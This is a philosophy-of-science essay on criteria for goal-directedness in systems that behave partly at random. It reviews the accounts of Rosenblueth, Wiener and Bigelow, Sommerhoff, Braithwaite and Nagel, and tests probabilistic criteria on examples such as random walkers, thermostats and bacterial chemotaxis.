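# Goal-directedness in stochastic systems: probabilistic criteria and quantitative measures

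## What is a goal-directed system, and what is it to explicate one?

A goal-directed system tends towards a particular end, its goal state, and compensates for disturbances along the way. Examples include animals looking for food and some engineered machines, and biologists also apply the description to single cells. The subject belongs to teleology, the explanation of things by their ends, which many natural scientists have distrusted since the seventeenth century. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) attributed this distrust mainly to the assumption that teleology requires a cause to come after its effect. They proposed to keep the concept of purpose without that assumption. Their essay grew out of a wartime attempt by Wiener and Bigelow to build a device that would predict the path of enemy aircraft. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, considers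 it central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of control by feedback in machines and animals.

Philosophers then looked for necessary and sufficient conditions for goal-directedness. Lee and McShea (2020) observe in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* that this search has produced no consensus and has mostly treated the property as all-or-none. Many real systems behave partly at random, and a criterion written for predictable systems may not work for them. This problem is separate from whether goal-directedness comes in degrees, though the two are easily confused.

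### Four cases

A homing torpedo steers by the sound of a target ship. In Lee and McShea's version of the example, the noise of a passing pod of whales draws the torpedo off course, and it turns back towards the ship once the whales have gone. It also finds the ship whether it starts from the south or the west.

A thermostat switches a heater on when a room falls below a set temperature and off again when the room is warm enough. Its goal is a temperature rather than a place, so "movement" towards the goal is a change in the state of the room. Pickering lists domestic thermostats and the governors of nineteenth-century steam engines among the devices that worked by negative feedback well before cybernetics. In negative feedback, the gap between the present state and the desired one drives a correction that shrinks it.

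The bacterium *Escherichia coli* moves towards higher concentrations of a chemical that attracts it, but it does not steer as the torpedo does. It swims straight for a while (a run), stops and turns in a random direction (a tumble), then runs again. Runs last longer when the concentration is increasing, which is enough to carry the bacterium up the gradient. The bias can be slight. Lee and McShea analysed film of bacteria in a narrow channel with a chemical gradient and found that, over most of the channel's length, only about 52 of every 100 half-second moves were towards the higher concentration.

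The last case is a marble in a bowl, which rolls about and comes to rest at the bottom.

Lee and McShea take two signs of goal-directedness from the earlier theorists Ernest Nagel and Gerd Sommerhoff. Persistence is the tendency to return to a course towards the goal after a disturbance, as the torpedo does after the whales. Plasticity is the tendency to reach the goal from different starting points or by different routes. The thermostat shows persistence when it restores the room's temperature after someone opens a window, and plasticity when it brings both a cold room and a cool one to the same setting. The bacterium shows persistence by making headway although small currents keep knocking it off course, and plasticity by doing so from the edge of a dish as well as from near the centre.

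The marble has both properties too. It rolls back when flicked, and it ends up in the same spot wherever on the rim it is released. Yet hardly anyone would say that it is trying to get there. This is probably because only the other three contain something that responds to their state relative to the goal and changes their behavior accordingly: a microphone and a rudder, a thermometer and a switch, a chemical sense and a swimming apparatus. Gravity and the shape of the bowl account for the marble's whole path, and mentioning a goal adds nothing to the explanation. This is only a first answer, since a detailed enough physical description would account for the torpedo's whole path as well.

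### Explication

Rosenblueth and his co-authors called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They conceded that this definition was "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but kept the concept because they found it useful. Such a concept needs what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication, which his 1950 book on probability (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy) describes as "transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one". Carnap called the old concept the explicandum and its replacement the explicatum. The two need not have the same meaning, and Maher (2010), in *Explication of Inductive Probability*, requires only that the precise concept be able to serve some of the same purposes as the vague one.

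Carnap judged explications by four standards: similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity (Justus 2011, *Carnap on concept determination*). Simplicity mattered least to him. Fruitfulness mattered a great deal, and for empirical concepts it meant roughly the number of law-like generalisations that the new concept makes possible. His example was the everyday word "fish", which once covered more or less any animal that lives in water, including whales. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept, *Piscis*, for cold-blooded vertebrates that have gills throughout life, because these animals have far more in common with one another than the inhabitants of water do. Justus points out that zoologists now exclude whales because of their ancestry, but the example still shows how much similarity Carnap would give up for fruitfulness.

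For goal-directedness, similarity requires that the torpedo, the thermostat and the bacterium count as goal-directed and that, other things being equal, the marble does not. Zoologists stopped classing whales as fish, and a follower of Carnap could likewise class the marble as goal-directed if the wider concept supported better generalisations. A philosopher who wants the exact content of the everyday notion would consider this a failure. P. F. Strawson objected more generally that replacing a concept changes the subject and leaves the philosophical problem unsolved. Carnap replied, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, that many such problems arise from the imprecision of ordinary language, so a sharper problem may rightly replace the old one. This reply is more convincing for some purposes than for others. A biologist who wants to compare the persistence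 of two species of migrating bird has little need to follow everyday usage, but someone who asks whether a thermostat really has a purpose may feel that a well-defined number answers a different question.

Carnap also distinguished three kinds of concept by their precision. Classificatory concepts, such as "warm" and "cold", sort things into kinds. Comparative concepts, such as "warmer than", order things. Quantitative concepts, such as temperature in degrees centigrade, assign numbers to things. He supposed that language acquired them in that order. Justus thinks Carnap had little evidence for this history, though later historical work on temperature largely supports it.

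A quantitative concept such as temperature determines an ordering, since 25 degrees is warmer than 20, but it does not determine a classification. Air at 25 degrees makes a room warm, while water at the same temperature makes a cold bath, so temperature alone does not determine what counts as "warm". A measurement can also conflict with what people feel. A person may feel that an object has become warmer when only their own body has changed, and Carnap wrote that people now go by the scientific concept in such conflicts. But he thought there might be no adequate quantitative measure for some psychological concepts, in which case the aim should be a good ordering or classification. Goal-directedness is close enough to psychology for that caution to apply.

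### Processes, policies and utilities

The state of a system at a given moment is everything about it that affects what happens to it next. The marble's state includes both its position and its velocity, because a marble at the bottom of the bowl may be at rest or rolling through. A process is deterministic if its present state determines its next state, as the marble's does in classical mechanics. It is stochastic if its present state determines only the probabilities of its next states, which are called transition probabilities.

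Lee and McShea illustrate goal-directedness with a walker on a number line. The goal is at zero, and the walker moves one unit at each tick. A perfect seeker always moves towards zero, while a random walker does so with probability one half. A walker with roughly the bias of the filmed bacteria would move from position 10 to position 9 with probability 0.52, and to position 11 with probability 0.48.

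A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A bacterium's policy might be to tumble within the next second with probability 0.1 if the concentration is rising and 0.3 if it is falling (invented figures). Transition probabilities depend on more than the policy, because the water also moves the bacterium.

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes nearer the supposed goal. For a thermostat set to 20 degrees, the utility could be the negative of the room's distance from 20, so that a room at 20 degrees scores 0 and a room at 17 scores −3. An observer may supply this function; the thermostat need not contain it.

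The expected value of a quantity is its average over the possible cases, each weighted by its probability. If the room will be at 20 degrees with probability 0.75 and at 16 with probability 0.25, the expected utility is 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × (−4) = −1. The bacterium-like walker gains 0.52 × 1 + 0.48 × (−1) = 0.04 units per move on average. If it starts far enough from zero, a hundred moves bring it only four units closer to zero on average.

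Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, their entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The perfect seeker's next move has an entropy of 0 because it is certain. The bacterium-like walker's next move has an entropy of about 0.999 bits, so it is almost exactly as hard to predict as a coin toss, even though the walker eventually reaches its goal. Low entropy does not indicate a goal either. Rosenblueth and colleagues gave the clock as an example of a machine whose performance is orderly but not purposeful, because it has no final condition to move towards.

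### Chance and degree

Ecologists have faced a similar choice over the concept of stability, and Justus describes two of their explications. In the first, from the mathematical theory of dynamical systems, an ecosystem at equilibrium is Lyapunov stable if, for every distance ε, however small, there is a distance δ such that a system that starts within δ of the equilibrium always stays within ε of it. In the second, from field studies, stability is the expected total biomass of the species in a community divided by the standard deviation of that total. For example, a meadow with an expected 500 grams of plants per plot and a standard deviation of 100 grams has a stability of 5.

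The Lyapunov condition is a yes-or-no test of the path a system follows after a disturbance, and it involves no probabilities. The biomass ratio is a number, and it makes sense only for something that fluctuates. An ecologist who moves from the condition to the ratio therefore replaces a test with a measure and also introduces probabilities, though either change is possible without the other. We can likewise add probabilities to an account of goal-directedness without turning it into a measure, or the reverse.

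Carnap's work on confirmation shows that a probabilistic criterion can still be yes-or-no. On one of his definitions, evidence confirms a hypothesis if the probability of the hypothesis, given the evidence, exceeds some threshold. Similarly, the bacterium could count as directed towards the food if and only if the probability that its next move takes it closer is greater than one half. It would then count as directed whether that probability was 0.52 or 0.99. With a threshold of 0.9, it would count as directed only in the second case. The choice of threshold needs a defence, but any threshold gives only two possible results.

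Goal-directedness can also come in degrees when no chance is involved. Suppose that two thermostats are deterministic, and that the first has a heater strong enough to hold the room at 20 degrees when the air outside is as cold as −15, while the second can do this only down to 5. On a mild day both bring the room back to 20 after someone has opened a window, so both pass a yes-or-no test. But the first can cope with outdoor temperatures 20 degrees lower, and this difference in plasticity can be measured without using probability.

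Whether a criterion should allow for chance is therefore a separate question from whether goal-directedness comes in degrees. The bacterium's random tumbles are a reason to want a criterion that allows for chance, but such a criterion could still be all-or-none, like that of Rosenblueth and his co-authors. Similarly, grading thermostats by how goal-directed they are does not explain how a system can be directed towards a goal and move at random. Lee and McShea address both chance and degree, using statistical measures of persistence and plasticity that vary by degree. They set no value above which a system counts as goal-directed, but they leave open that a threshold on the persistence scale, or some critical combination of persistence and plasticity, may turn out to be the necessary and sufficient condition that philosophers were looking for.

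## What did the early explications say, and where do they assume determinism?

Rosenblueth and his co-authors, Sommerhoff, Richard Braithwaite and Nagel all tried to define goal-directedness in causal terms, without mentioning purposes. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, treats their accounts as versions of one theory, which Nagel named the system-property view. According to this theory, a system's present organisation and behaviour make it goal-directed, regardless of its evolutionary history or its designer's intentions. For example, a weapon may home in on the wrong people whatever its designer intended. Defining goal-directedness by intentions would also be circular, because an intention is itself directed at an end.

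Wallenmaier (1973), in *An Explication of the Physiological Concept of Function*, a doctoral thesis in philosophy, objected that the models of Sommerhoff and Nagel cover only deterministic processes and yield only a classificatory concept. The first objection is largely correct, but the second is less fair, because both accounts refer to a range of conditions, and some ranges are larger than others.

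### Negative feedback

Rosenblueth and colleagues defined teleology by dividing behaviour into narrower and narrower classes. They counted any change in an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it, and passive if the energy comes from outside, as when someone throws a stone. This excludes the marble in the bowl, which moves only because someone flicks or drops it. Active behaviour is either purposeful or "purposeless (or random)", and they called purposeful behaviour "teleological" only if it involves feedback.

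Feedback guides the torpedo all the way to the ship, because the error (the gap between the torpedo's present state and its goal) keeps controlling the rudder. A snake striking at a frog has no such guidance, because the strike is over before a nerve impulse could travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" classes the strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback, but also says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. The second statement probably means that the snake needs a signal from the frog at some point, and it gets one before it strikes.

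Feedback does not guarantee that a machine will reach its goal. A machine that follows a moving light may turn too sharply and overshoot. It then receives a stronger signal to turn back, overshoots further in the other direction, and eventually misses the light. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this to patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths. The error controls the machine's movements throughout, so the machine satisfies the definition without reaching its goal.

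Lee and McShea class "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" as an account of internal mechanisms, but it calls its own method "behavioristic" because the method leaves out an object's internal structure. "Behavioristic" seems the better label, because an observer can find out whether a torpedo uses feedback by moving the target and watching whether the torpedo turns, without opening it.

The definition does not require the error to determine the correction. The essay addresses determinism directly only at the end, where the authors write that systems with and without teleology are "deterministic when the behavior considered belongs to the realm where determinism applies". This leaves open how to treat systems outside that realm. The authors wanted to show that teleology and determinism are compatible, and for that they needed to claim only that a deterministic system can have a purpose.

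Their use of "random" to mean "purposeless" is more of a problem. They had in mind things like a roulette wheel, but the wording suggests that chance and purpose exclude each other. *E. coli* is a counterexample, since it turns in random directions and still makes its way towards food. Its behaviour can count as feedback if a signal may control the probability of an action as well as the action itself. Their paper gives the movements of single-celled organisms as examples of feedback but does not discuss this possibility.

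### Directive correlation

In *Analytical Biology* (1950), Sommerhoff started from the idea that an adaptive response is appropriate to its circumstances. Wallenmaier illustrates this with body temperature. Hotter weather warms the inside of the body and also makes it sweat more, and the two effects together keep the internal temperature normal. The outside temperature is the coenetic variable, Sommerhoff's term for a variable whose value at an initial time t₀ influences both the circumstances E and the response R at a later time t₁. E and R together produce the goal, or focal condition, G at t₂.

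Sommerhoff required this to hold for a set of possible values of the coenetic variable, and not only for its actual value. Call the set V, and write E(c) and R(c) for the circumstances and the response that follow when the coenetic variable has the value c. In this notation, the response is directively correlated with the circumstances if two conditions hold:

- any change in c within V changes both E(c) and R(c);
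- for any values c and c′ in V, E(c) and R(c′) together cause G if and only if c = c′.

Suppose a room at 20 degrees loses 1 kilowatt of heat when it is 10 degrees outside, 2 kilowatts when it is 0, and 3 kilowatts when it is −10. A heater connected to an outdoor thermometer supplies 1, 2 or 3 kilowatts accordingly. Three rates of heat loss and three heater settings make nine pairs, and only the three matching pairs keep the room at 20. The outdoor temperature determines both the heat loss and the heater setting, so only matching pairs occur. A heater stuck at 2 kilowatts would also keep the room at 20 when it is 0 outside, but only by coincidence, because its output would not vary with the weather.

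The heater in this example receives no feedback, so if someone opens a window, the room cools and the heater doesn't respond. Directive correlation is therefore different from negative feedback, and a system has it only with respect to a particular coenetic variable. The heater is directed towards 20 degrees when the weather changes, but not when someone opens a window.

Sommerhoff's definition assumes determinism in two places. First, the expressions E(c) and R(c) make sense only if each value of the coenetic variable leads to one set of circumstances and one response. In the wording that Wallenmaier quotes, a variation in the coenetic variable "implies variation of both". Second, the definition requires that "all pairs of corresponding members, but no other pairs" cause the goal, so each pair must either produce the goal or fail to. Either assumption can fail while the other holds. A heater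 might respond to the weather with perfect reliability while random draughts disturbed the room, or it might respond unreliably in a room without draughts.

Sommerhoff's requirement that "no other pairs" produce the goal causes trouble even in a deterministic system. The heater supplies 2.1 kilowatts when it is −1 outside, and the same output would bring the room to 21 degrees when it is 0 outside. If any temperature from 19 to 21 is good enough, this mismatched pair would also produce the goal, and the heater would fail the definition only because its goal allows a range of temperatures.

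### Plasticity as a range of conditions

In *Scientific Explanation* (1953), Braithwaite defined goal-directedness by plasticity, which Lee and McShea summarise as movement towards the goal under a variety of circumstances. He required neither feedback nor a common cause of the circumstances and the response. For a system in a given starting state, let F be the set of possible circumstances in which it reaches the goal. The system is plastic if F has more than one member. For the torpedo, F would include a ship to the north and a ship to the east, in calm water or in a moderate current, but not in a current too fast for the torpedo to travel against.

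This definition of plasticity assumes that the starting state and the circumstances determine whether the system reaches the goal. Otherwise, some circumstances would be neither in F nor outside it. For example, a walker with the same bias as the filmed bacteria, starting ten units from zero, may or may not reach zero within a hundred moves, and its circumstances don't determine which.

### Nagel's interacting parts

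In *The Structure of Science* (1961), Nagel, who acknowledged a heavy debt to Sommerhoff, described a system of several parts, each with its own state variable, such as A, B and C for a system with three parts. Some combinations of their values put the system in its goal state, or G-state. A primary variation is a change in one part, say A, that would by itself take the system out of the G-state. An adaptive variation is a change in the other parts that compensates for it. Nagel required that, for each value of A within a certain range, there is "a unique pair of values" of B and C that keeps the system in a G-state.

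Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* illustrates this approach with mammalian blood, which stays at about 90 per cent water. Let A be the net flow of water into the blood from drinking and sweating, B the rate at which the kidneys remove water from the blood, and C the rate at which the muscles release water into it. The system is in its goal state when gains equal losses, so that A + C = B. The figures below, in millilitres per hour, are invented.

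| | A: drinking and sweating | B: removed by kidneys | C: released by muscles | Net gain (A + C − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At rest | 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| The animal drinks | +30 | 60 | 60 | +30 |
| Kidneys and muscles compensate | +30 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| The animal sweats | −30 | 60 | 60 | −30 |
| Kidneys and muscles compensate | −30 | 40 | 70 | 0 |

If the kidneys can work only at 40, 60 or 80 and the muscles only at 50, 60 or 70, then for each value of A, exactly one of the nine pairs of settings balances it. If the organs could also work at the rates in between, 65 and 65 would balance the blood of a resting animal as well as 60 and 60 do. The balancing pair would no longer be unique, but the animal would regulate its blood just as well. Nagel's condition is therefore stricter than regulation requires.

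Uniqueness concerns which settings would restore the balance, not whether the organs will adopt them. Another part of Nagel's account guarantees that they will, and this is where he assumes determinism. In Wallenmaier's summary, an adaptive variation follows every primary variation throughout the period in question. Together with uniqueness, this condition means that a disturbance in one part fixes exactly what the other parts do next. Kidneys that responded to 95 drinks out of 100 would not meet it. The philosopher Patrick Suppes had a similar complaint about Nagel's book as a whole, writing in the encyclopedia entry *Ernest Nagel* (Suppes, 2006) that the book's treatment of causality was "too centered on determinism".

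Nagel also required the variables to be independent. As Bedau states the condition, any value of one variable must, within limits, be compatible with any values of the others at the same moment. The laws of nature allow the kidneys to remove 40, 60 or 80 millilitres an hour whether the animal has been drinking or sweating. The rates match only because of how the body connects them. Nagel's own example was the Watt governor, whose spinning arms spread as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce its supply of steam. When the governor is detached from the engine, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. Nagel wanted the condition to exclude the pendulum, whose restoring force depends on its displacement by a law of nature.

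But in any working regulator the compensation does depend on the disturbance. Nagel acknowledged this in response to criticism from the philosopher Andrew Woodfield, and revised the condition so that the variables need to be independent only apart from the balance that the system itself brings about. Bedau argues that marbles in bowls can satisfy even this version.

This kind of independence differs from statistical independence. Two variables are statistically independent if learning the value of one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. In the blood example, we can predict exactly what an animal's kidneys will do next from how much it has drunk, so drinking and kidney activity are statistically dependent. They still satisfy Nagel's condition, which concerns the combinations that the laws of nature permit.

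Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, reports that Nagel spoke in those lectures of variables that no *known* laws of nature connect. Whether a system is goal-directed may then depend on the current state of science, and Nagel accepted this consequence. He was less committed to a sharp boundary between goal-directed and other systems than his definition suggests. Physicists before Newton thought of falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed, and Nagel already considered it an open question in 1961 whether the modern distinction always has an objective basis.

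### Ordering systems by their ranges

Wallenmaier objected that, on these models, a system that copes with only two values of a disturbance counts the same as one that copes with 25. This is true if we ask only whether each system is goal-directed. But Nagel had also written that a system's goal state is more persistent when the system compensates for a wider range of disturbances. If someone could specify a measure of this range, Nagel wrote, it would give the system's "degree of directive organization" with respect to that disturbance. Wallenmaier quotes this passage and presents his own measure as one way to follow up the suggestion.

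Ranges provide a comparative concept even without a measure. One system is more plastic than another if it copes with everything the other copes with and more. By this rule, a thermostat with a strong heater is more plastic than an otherwise identical one with a weak heater. The same rule works for Sommerhoff's set V and Braithwaite's set F, provided the two systems have the same goal and face the same kind of disturbance.

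The rule gives no answer when neither range contains the other. Suppose one thermostat controls a powerful heater and works at outdoor temperatures from −15 to 20, while another controls a weak heater and an air conditioner and works from 5 to 35. Each works at some temperatures where the other fails, so neither is more plastic than the other, and they are not equally plastic either.

Different measures rank the two thermostats differently. The range of the thermostat with the powerful heater is 35 degrees wide and that of the one with the air conditioner is 30, so the powerful heater ranks higher by width. But in a city where the temperature always stays between 22 and 35 degrees, the thermostat with the air conditioner keeps the room at 20 every day and the other never does. Counting days weights each temperature by its probability, even though both thermostats are deterministic. Width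 can't be used to compare disturbances of different kinds. One torpedo might cope with strong currents but not with noisy decoys, and another with decoys but not with currents, and there is no obvious way to compare the speed of a current with the loudness of a decoy.

Nagel's proposed degree of goal-directedness also does not measure reliability. It depends on how many disturbances a system can compensate for, on the assumption that compensation always succeeds within this range. Wallenmaier thought this unrealistic for physiology. Many of the body's signals travel as hormones in the bloodstream, and such a signal will very probably, but not certainly, reach its target.

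Rosenblueth and colleagues ranked predictive behaviour by how many paths the actor must predict. A cat chasing a mouse predicts the mouse's path, which is first-order prediction. Someone throwing a stone at a moving target must predict the paths of both the stone and the target, which is second-order, and shooting with a bow requires a still higher order. They thought rats and dogs probably could not manage third- or fourth-order prediction. This ranks purposeful behaviour by its complexity and does not imply that the cat is less goal-directed than the archer.

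### Missing and impossible goals

Lee and McShea report that Israel Scheffler objected in 1959 to making negative feedback the criterion of goal-directedness. People sometimes look for things that do not exist, such as the Holy Grail or the philosopher's stone. Such an object cannot send out signals, so no feedback from it can guide the search.

The objection works against the phrase "signals from the goal", which Rosenblueth and colleagues used, but that phrase does not fit the thermostat either. When a room is at 17 degrees, there is no 20-degree room to send a signal. The thermostat compares the actual temperature with a setting. The essay's closing definition allows for this, since it refers only to the difference between the object's present state and the final state interpreted as its purpose. A defender of feedback could say that the knight also compares what he finds with a description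 of the Grail, but would then have to explain, without mentioning goals, what makes something in the knight's head a description of what he is looking for.

Scheffler had a related objection to Braithwaite, whose account relies on the conditions under which similar behaviour has succeeded in the past. For example, a cat may crouch in front of a mousehole even though nothing comes out. Braithwaite could drop the requirement that the cat succeed, but then its crouching is as consistent with hunting a bird as with hunting a mouse. Tugby calls this underdetermination, because the cat's behaviour does not determine its goal.

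Woodfield and others noted the natural reply that the cat would have chased a mouse if one had appeared. Tugby argues that the most obvious versions of this reply either have counterexamples or become vacuous, and that definitions of dispositions such as fragility have the same problem. A fragile glass in thick packaging would not break if someone dropped it. Similarly, the cat may be hunting a mouse even if a nearby dog would scare the cat away as soon as the mouse came out. We could add "unless something interferes", but if interference means anything that stops the cat from chasing the mouse, the claim is only that the cat would chase the mouse unless it did not. Tugby suggests treating goal-directedness as a real property that may not be reducible to anything simpler, which would avoid the problem but give up the aim of defining goal-directedness in purely causal terms.

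Impossible goals are an even harder problem, which Douglas Ehring raised against Nagel in 1984, according to Lee and McShea. For example, someone might spend years trying to construct, with compass and straightedge, a square with exactly the same area as a given circle, which mathematicians have proved impossible. Nagel required that a system be able to adjust its variables until it finds a combination that achieves the goal, but here no such combination exists. Braithwaite's set F is empty for the same reason. Appealing to other circumstances does not help, because the construction would fail in all of them.

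A defender could drop success from the definition and ask only whether the person corrects the errors she finds. The definition would then need a way to tell corrections from other changes. In this case, a correction could be a change that brings her square closer to the area of the circle, even if she can never match it exactly. But someone trying to prove a false theorem is just as clearly pursuing a goal, and it is much less clear what would make one failed proof closer to success than another.

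## What goes wrong when the process is random?

Wallenmaier wanted an account of goal-directedness that would cover processes governed by chance. In *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* (2012), Suppes noted a "surprising and important omission" in the discussion of biological explanation: the probabilistic and statistical concepts that biologists have used since Galton and Pearson. Biologists state many functional explanations statistically, and Suppes thought this would strengthen Nagel's case against reducing biology to physics and chemistry. He did not, however, ask for a probabilistic definition of goal-directedness. In his *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited* (1980), he had called Nagel's requirements of plasticity, persistence and independent variables "reasonable" and said nothing about chance.

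Suppes was silent on this point, but not because he believed in determinism. In *Indeterminism or Instability, Does It Matter?*, he described himself as a sceptic about determinism and suggested that the useful contrast may be between stable and unstable phenomena. If he was right to be sceptical, definitions like Nagel's need restating, and replacing "reaches the goal" with "probably reaches the goal" is not enough.

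### A walker on a line

The walker on the number line now steps towards zero with probability p and away from it with probability 1 − p. Three such walkers start 100 units from zero. The seeker has p = 0.52, roughly the bias of the filmed bacteria, the drifter (the random walker) has p = 0.5, and the avoider has p = 0.48.

Let r be the probability that a walker ever gets one unit closer to zero than it is now. It may do so immediately, with probability p. Otherwise it steps away, and must then get one unit closer twice. Therefore

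r = p + (1 − p)r².

This equation has two solutions, r = 1 and r = p/(1 − p), and the smaller one is the correct probability. That gives r = 1 for the seeker and the drifter, and r = 0.48/0.52, or about 0.92, for the avoider. A walker that starts d units away has to get one unit closer d times, so its probability of ever reaching zero is r to the power d. From 100 units away, the seeker and the drifter reach zero with probability 1, and the avoider with probability 0.92308¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0003.

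A similar argument gives m, the expected number of steps to get one unit closer. The walker always takes one step, and with probability 1 − p it then has two units to make up, so m = 1 + 2(1 − p)m. When p is greater than one half, the solution is m = 1/(2p − 1). The seeker needs an average of 25 steps per unit and 2,500 for the whole distance. For the drifter, the equation becomes m = 1 + m, which has no finite solution. Half of all drifters arrive within about 22,000 steps, and every drifter is certain to arrive eventually, but the expected time is infinite because a few excursions are so long that they outweigh all the others in the average.

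| | p | Probability of ever reaching zero | Expected steps | Probability of arriving within 2,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker | 0.52 | 1 | 2,500 | 0.59 |
| Drifter | 0.50 | 1 | infinite | 0.05 |
| Avoider | 0.48 | 0.0003 | infinite (most never arrive) | 0.0002 |

Plasticity, or reaching the goal from many starting points, has one meaning for a deterministic system but at least three for a random one. None of these three singles out the seeker. If plasticity means that the system can reach the goal, all three walkers qualify. If it means that the system reaches the goal with probability 1, only the seeker and the drifter qualify. If it means that the system reaches the goal whatever steps it happens to take, none qualifies, because even the seeker could step away from zero forever, though with probability zero.

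Lee and McShea point out that an entity moving at random in one or two dimensions will always reach the goal eventually, unless boundaries or repelling forces prevent it. They therefore measure plasticity by the length of the path, not by whether the entity arrives. In three dimensions, random movement is less likely to reach the goal. For example, a random walker on a cubic grid has only about a one-in-three chance of ever returning to its starting point. If arrival were the only criterion, an aimless system could become goal-directed just by being confined to a flat surface, which would be odd.

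Persistence is no better as a criterion. If someone pushes the drifter 50 or even 5,000 units further from zero, it will still come back with probability 1.

Requiring a goal-directed system to stay at its goal once it gets there would exclude systems that reliably return to it. In Lee and McShea's version, the walker meets this requirement by stipulation, because it stops at zero. If it instead keeps moving, and steps from zero to either side with equal probability, even a perfect seeker (p = 1) spends only half its time at zero, because every second step takes it away. The seeker with p = 0.52 is at zero on one tick in 26, and its average distance from zero is 12.5 units. A thermostat likewise keeps a room near 20 degrees but rarely at exactly 20.

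With a wider goal, the criterion "spends most of its time near the goal" separates the seeker from the drifter, but only on an endless line. There, the seeker spends 95 per cent of its time within 37 units of zero in the long run, while the drifter's share of time in that region shrinks towards nothing. With a wall 37 units from zero on each side, the drifter never leaves the region, so it meets the criterion too. Lee and McShea describe a similar real case, in which a bacterium near the edge of a dish tends to move towards food at the centre whether or not the food attracts it, because the edge blocks most of the other directions.

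### A probability threshold

The most obvious repair is to require that the system reach its goal with high probability. In *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation*, Koons (1998) builds a similar threshold into causation. He says a cause makes its effect "either necessary or highly probable", and he prefers the probabilistic version. He then uses causation to define biological functions, so his threshold does not apply directly to reaching a goal, but a defender of Braithwaite could borrow it. The set F would then contain the circumstances in which the system reaches the goal with probability at least, say, 0.9.

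The drifter passes this test because it eventually arrives with probability 1. Adding a time limit can exclude it, but the result depends on the limit, and neither walker's properties determine which limit to use. Within 2,500 steps, the seeker arrives with probability 0.59 and the drifter with probability 0.05, so a threshold of 0.5 correctly passes the seeker and excludes the drifter. A threshold of 0.9 would exclude both, but if the limit were about 630,000 steps, the drifter would pass even at 0.9.

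A threshold on the probability of success also excludes goal-directed systems that usually fail. A torpedo that hits its target three times in ten, in waters full of decoys, is steering towards the ship even when it misses. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would include it, but another torpedo in worse conditions would then fall just below the threshold.

Whether a system counts as goal-directed can also depend on how much behaviour we consider at once. Suppose that an animal's kidneys correctly compensate for each drink with probability 0.95, independently of the others. They meet a threshold of 0.9 for any single drink. But the probability that they compensate for all of the next ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6, so they fail the same threshold for the ten drinks together. This doesn't happen with a deterministic criterion, because a system that is certain to compensate for each drink is certain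 to compensate for all ten.

A threshold on the single step, such as p greater than one half, needs no time limit and classifies all three walkers correctly. It works because exactly half of the available steps on a line lead towards zero. On a square grid, a walker directly in line with its goal has four possible moves, and only one takes it closer. A walker that makes that move 40 per cent of the time fails the one-half threshold, even though 40 per cent is well above the 25 per cent expected at random.

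### A comparison with chance

This suggests dropping the fixed threshold and requiring only that the system's behaviour make the goal more probable than it would be by chance. The unlucky torpedo meets this criterion if a torpedo that turned its rudder at random would hit the ship less than three times in ten. The drifter cannot meet it, because its behaviour is the chance baseline.

The comparison still cannot use the probability of eventually reaching the goal, because that probability is already 1 for the drifter and the seeker cannot raise it. The comparison must therefore either include the time limit again or apply to single moves. But the chance baseline can also be 1 for a single move. In a corner of Lee and McShea's grid, every available move brings the walker closer to the goal, so even a perfect seeker cannot do better than chance.

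"Chance" can also be defined in more than one way. A bacterium that swims in random directions is more likely to bump into food than one that cannot swim. Random swimming therefore counts as directed towards food if the baseline is staying still, but not if the baseline is random swimming at the same speed. The second baseline seems better here, but for a system such as a thermostat it is less clear what acting at random would mean. It might mean switching the heater on half the time, or switching it on as often as the thermostat does but at random moments. In cold weather, these would produce very different room temperatures.

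Even with an agreed baseline, a system can raise the probability of something that is not its goal. A bacterium that swims up a sugar gradient is more likely than a drifting one to reach whatever else is near the sugar, including a poison. Koons gives the inanimate example of ice that keeps a crack in a rock open. The ice makes an open crack more probable, but nobody would say that it is there for that purpose or that it is trying to keep the crack open.

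Behaviour that serves a goal can also lower the goal's probability, at least on a crude comparison. Koons discusses an animal that responds to massive injuries by sharply reducing its metabolic rate. The response occurs only when much else in the body has already failed, so animals that show it are less likely to have their other functions in working order than animals that do not. Koons therefore asks whether, given the injuries, the response makes the remaining functions more likely to succeed. This correction seems right, and it also applies to the torpedo, which turns hardest when it is furthest off course. But we have to know which circumstances to hold fixed before we can compare the probabilities.

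Some goal-seeking systems do worse than chance even on a fair comparison. The machine that overshoots the light it is seeking may lose it sooner than a machine that turns at random. Rosenblueth and his co-authors would still have called the overshooting machine's behaviour purposeful, but it would fail a test that requires doing better than chance.

### A higher expected value

Both tests so far treat reaching the goal as all or nothing, so a torpedo that misses by a metre counts the same as one that misses by a kilometre. A utility function can score the closer miss higher. We could call a system directed towards a goal if its behaviour gives a higher expected utility than the chance baseline. For the walkers, let the utility be the negative of the distance from zero.

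This test gives a different result for each of the three walkers and does not require a time limit. Suppose that many drifters start at 100 and stop if they reach zero. Each step is as likely to add a unit as to remove one, so the group's average distance stays at 100 however many have arrived. After 22,000 steps, half of them are at zero and the other half are on average 200 units away. The seekers' average distance falls by 0.04 units per step until some of them begin to arrive, and the avoiders' average distance increases.

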